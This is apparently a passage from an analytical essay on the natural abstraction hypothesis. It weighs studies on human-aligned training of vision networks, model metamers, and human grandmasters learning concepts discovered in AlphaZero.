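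The first step somewhat supports Wentworth's view. A linear formula can stretch, rotate and mix the quantities a network already has, but it cannot compute complicated new ones, so most of what the network needed to answer like a person must already have been there, but weighted wrongly. The translation is moderately short by the test of translation length. If x has 1,000 numbers, the formula has about a million adjustable numbers, though the researchers penalised changes that would disturb the existing arrangement. The result still needs to be compared with that of an untrained network.

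Harwood can answer that networks should not need this much help to learn a shared abstraction. The networks had learned from ordinary photographs, and many had become very good at their tasks, but they did not group animals together until somebody trained them on human opinions. If the groupings people use are the most efficient accurate ones, a network under pressure to be efficient should have found them.

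Wentworth could reply that the networks' training task was too narrow, since a classifier can tell lizards, fish and ferns apart without placing lizards nearer to fish than to ferns. But Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are far more general than any image classifier. Both did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better, but clearly worse than the networks with the extra training. Newer models have since replaced both Gemini models, so the result mainly shows that the breadth of a 2025 model was not enough.

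A more interesting reply is that the human groupings were useful. After the extra training, the networks did better in 32 of 40 tests in which they had to learn categories from a single labelled picture of each. Their accuracy on photographs chosen to fool image classifiers also rose, by up to 9.5 percentage points. It would be odd for a mere human quirk to help a machine learn other things, but people had also defined the categories in these tests. Copying people's ideas about similarity should help a network predict people's labels, whether or not those ideas reflect the structure of the world. A better test would measure whether the training helped with a task that has no human labels, such as predicting how objects in a video will move.

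The networks also became more like one another. This was expected because they had all learned to imitate the same teacher, so it is not good evidence of convergence.

### What a network ignores

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to see what information networks discard. Metamers are physically different inputs that a system processes as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light on a screen can look identical to pure yellow light.

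To make a metamer for a network, the researchers recorded the network's activity at one stage as it processed a natural photograph. They then gradually altered random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Every later stage also responded in nearly the same way, so the network classified the altered noise as it had classified the photograph. If people and the network ignored the same details, people should also recognise the photograph's subject in the altered noise. This is a lenient test, since people could tell the two images apart and still pass it.

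People chose from 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could usually recognise metamers from the early stages of a network, but they did worse at later stages and were close to guessing at the last ones. The results were similar for all ten standard vision networks, including five trained on larger collections of pictures. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. Two networks that recognised spoken words gave similar results, with people choosing from 793 words. Late-stage metamers from networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise, so human labels were not the cause. Changes to the networks' design or training made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural pictures or sounds.

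Feather and colleagues then showed the metamers to other networks. How well people recognised one network's metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks recognised them. Each network therefore ignores things that people and other networks do not, in addition to what the task requires it to ignore, so the networks do not share a concept of a dog that people lack.

The networks therefore fail to converge with one another as well as with people, although only on pictures that would never occur naturally. A defender can reply that the hypothesis concerns good summaries of the actual world, which contains none of this noise. Two thermometers may agree at everyday temperatures and disagree inside a furnace, and we would still say that both measure temperature. This is a reasonable defence of claim 1d. It is less help to anyone who hopes to use a network's concepts for alignment, because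 Wentworth wants a translation that stays accurate when a system optimises strongly for a goal. A system that searched for whatever most strongly activated its concept of a happy person might well find something like a metamer.

The experiments are several years old and used networks far smaller than current multimodal models. *MAME*, a 2026 paper presenting a method that uses people's responses to find metamers, still cites many reports of significant differences between people and advanced networks.

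### What chess players learned from AlphaZero

Most of these machines learned from human photographs or text, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It had never seen a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from its internal activity after training. Its knowledge of openings developed rapidly at about the same time as many of these concepts became predictable.

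This is some of the best evidence for claim 1d, because AlphaZero learned without human descriptions. Its main weakness is that chess is a small domain with fixed rules, in which people and AlphaZero have the same goal, so Harwood could expect some agreement too. The researchers also looked only for human concepts, so they could not have found concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to people. The researchers first looked for parts of the network where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games. They recorded the activity for 17,184 positions and counted the independent directions it covered. AlphaZero's games covered more directions in two late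 layers, so the researchers searched for concepts there.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with clearly worse ones from the same position. Let z⁺ be the network's activity at some point in the preferred line and z⁻ its activity at the same point in a worse line. A candidate concept was a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, for which

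v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step compared. In words, the preferred line contains at least as much of the concept throughout. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

The candidate concepts then had to pass two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system without the concept improved at the relevant positions after studying examples. It also had to be new, meaning that it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) reports that one filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the other removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both.

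For each surviving concept, the researchers collected positions in which AlphaZero's best plan relied on it. In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and attack the weakened enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. The researchers found it hard to name such concepts without oversimplifying them, so they taught them with examples alone.

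Their pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then tried new ones, for a total of 36 to 48 puzzles each. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson, though the teaching failed for one of the concepts. Their comments also showed that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

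Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary, and it was very small, with only four players. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. If a third of the puzzles came before the lesson and a third after it, one extra correct answer would raise a player's score by 6 to 8 percentage points. The researchers describe no control group, so some of the gain could have come from practice, or from learning that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, surprising moves. A player could start choosing such moves without learning any particular concept.

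The selection of concepts matters even more for claim 1c, which says that general systems can learn *all* natural abstractions. The researchers discarded every candidate that another machine could not learn from examples, which removed the concepts people were least likely to be able to learn. Many of the discarded candidates were probably not concepts but directions that happened to satisfy the inequality, so the 98% does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people cannot learn, and the study cannot provide a better estimate. It does show that people can probably learn some concepts from a machine that developed them without human help, even when nobody can explain the concepts in words. This partly answers Brill's worry that a general mind might be unable to understand abstractions another agent has already built.

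In a fairer test of claim 1c, researchers would sample at random from the concepts shown to improve AlphaZero's play, including those the other machine failed to learn, and teach them to one group of players. A second group would study AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen without regard to any concept. If the first group still learned most of the sampled concepts and the second did not, the claim would have passed a serious test. If the first group failed, a defender could say that the concepts were too big for a human brain, which Chan, Lang and Jenner allow as an exception. The researchers would therefore have to measure each concept's size before the lessons began.
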